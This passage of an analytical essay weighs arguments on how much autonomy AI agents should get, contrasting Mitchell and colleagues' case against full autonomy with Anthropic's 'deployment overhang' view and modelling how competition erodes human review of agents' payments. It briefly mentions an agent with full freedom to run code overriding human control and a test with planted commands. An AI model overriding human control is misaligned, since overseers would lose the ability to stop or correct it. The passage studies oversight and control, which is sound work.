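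Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions of that kind. It applies less well to routine work, because a clerk approving her hundredth refund has no independent evidence to compare, and the decision is neither rare nor obviously momentous.

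The weakest point in their case is their definition of full autonomy. Their table of levels applies the term to any agent that writes and runs new code, which would include many ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere they limit it to agents that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". The broad definition would rule out an agent working in a sealed test environment, where it can do little harm, but allow one that uses a ready-made tool to pay out unlimited refunds. The narrow definition fits their argument better, because they worry most that an agent with complete freedom to run code could override human control.

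Another objection is that a greater benefit can justify more risk, as in the delegation model. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for partial autonomy. They reject it for full autonomy because they foresee many harms and no clear benefit from giving up all human control. Supporters of artificial general intelligence hope it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. Their review of values is a reasoned judgement, though, and doesn't measure how often more autonomous agents cause harm.

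Anthropic has the opposite concern, that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition were part of the cause. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

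Anthropic concludes that it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people must supervise agents. Requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

The evidence for an overhang is weaker than the argument against compulsory approval. METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate in tests where mistakes had no real consequences, which does not justify supervising agents less. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not how long the model works. A long turn also doesn't show that the work was good. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test the result, and Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may change more slowly in fields where checking the work takes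 as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic also sells these agents. However, its later experiment with planted commands supports its claim about compulsory approval, since testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

A critic can reply that someone who is able to intervene may still do so too late. Anthropic's answer is to invest in monitoring, in tools that let users redirect an agent, and in training models to stop when they are unsure. The disagreement is over whether these measures are enough. Researchers have not yet compared watching an agent with approving its actions, which could settle the question.

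The two positions otherwise conflict less than they seem to. A shop with a capped payment tool, delayed refunds and a working off switch could satisfy both, since Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for a person to approve every action and Anthropic doesn't ask for agents that nobody can stop. They differ on who has to prove their case when evidence is missing. Mitchell and colleagues would withhold the last step of autonomy unless someone shows a benefit that justifies the danger, while Anthropic would hold back rules requiring particular forms of supervision until someone shows that they work. Both can be right, because removing the last means of stopping an agent is much harder to correct than leaving out an approval prompt.

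*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes a middle position by leaving the level of autonomy to the developer. But developers and their customers choose that level while competing with others.

### What competition does to the calculation

Kolt describes AI companies as being in "a fierce race to win market share" with their agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the usual tests also encourage developers to automate more, because they measure how accurately an agent completes tasks on its own. An agent that stops to ask a useful question may get no credit for it.

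MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI* summarises a 2025 survey with more than 2,000 respondents. Over a third of the companies were already deploying agents, and another 44% planned to. The survey found that companies were more enthusiastic about agents than ready for them, and that many had not settled who was accountable. It also warns that too much supervision can cancel out the benefits of autonomy. None of this shows that a company removed a safeguard because a rival had done so, and direct evidence of that is thin.

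The arithmetic of the review rule still shows how this could happen. A competitor that stops reviewing its agent's payments immediately saves $3 on each one and can lower its prices. The errors it no longer catches cost more than that on average, but if most of the loss comes from rare events, the competitor will probably get through its first year without one. By then, a more careful company may have lost customers or given up its own reviews. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on safeguards against rare losses, because dropping them saves money every month and the losses they prevent almost never appear in the accounts.

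The pressure is greater when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose each $500 error costs the company only $100, and its suppliers or customers bear the rest. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors still prevents $8 of harm per payment, but saves the company only $1.60. If each review costs $3, the company will drop it, even if it calculates perfectly and looks years ahead.

A rule that binds all competitors can remove the advantage of cutting the safeguard, which strengthens the case for the kind of common limit Mitchell and colleagues want. But if the rule requires only that somebody approves each payment, companies can compete by spending less on the approval. A ten-cent review in which somebody approves the payment without checking it meets the rule as well as a $3 review that catches 80% of the errors. Making the company pay the full $500 for an error gives it a reason to care whether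 the review works, if it can afford to pay and somebody traces the error back to it.
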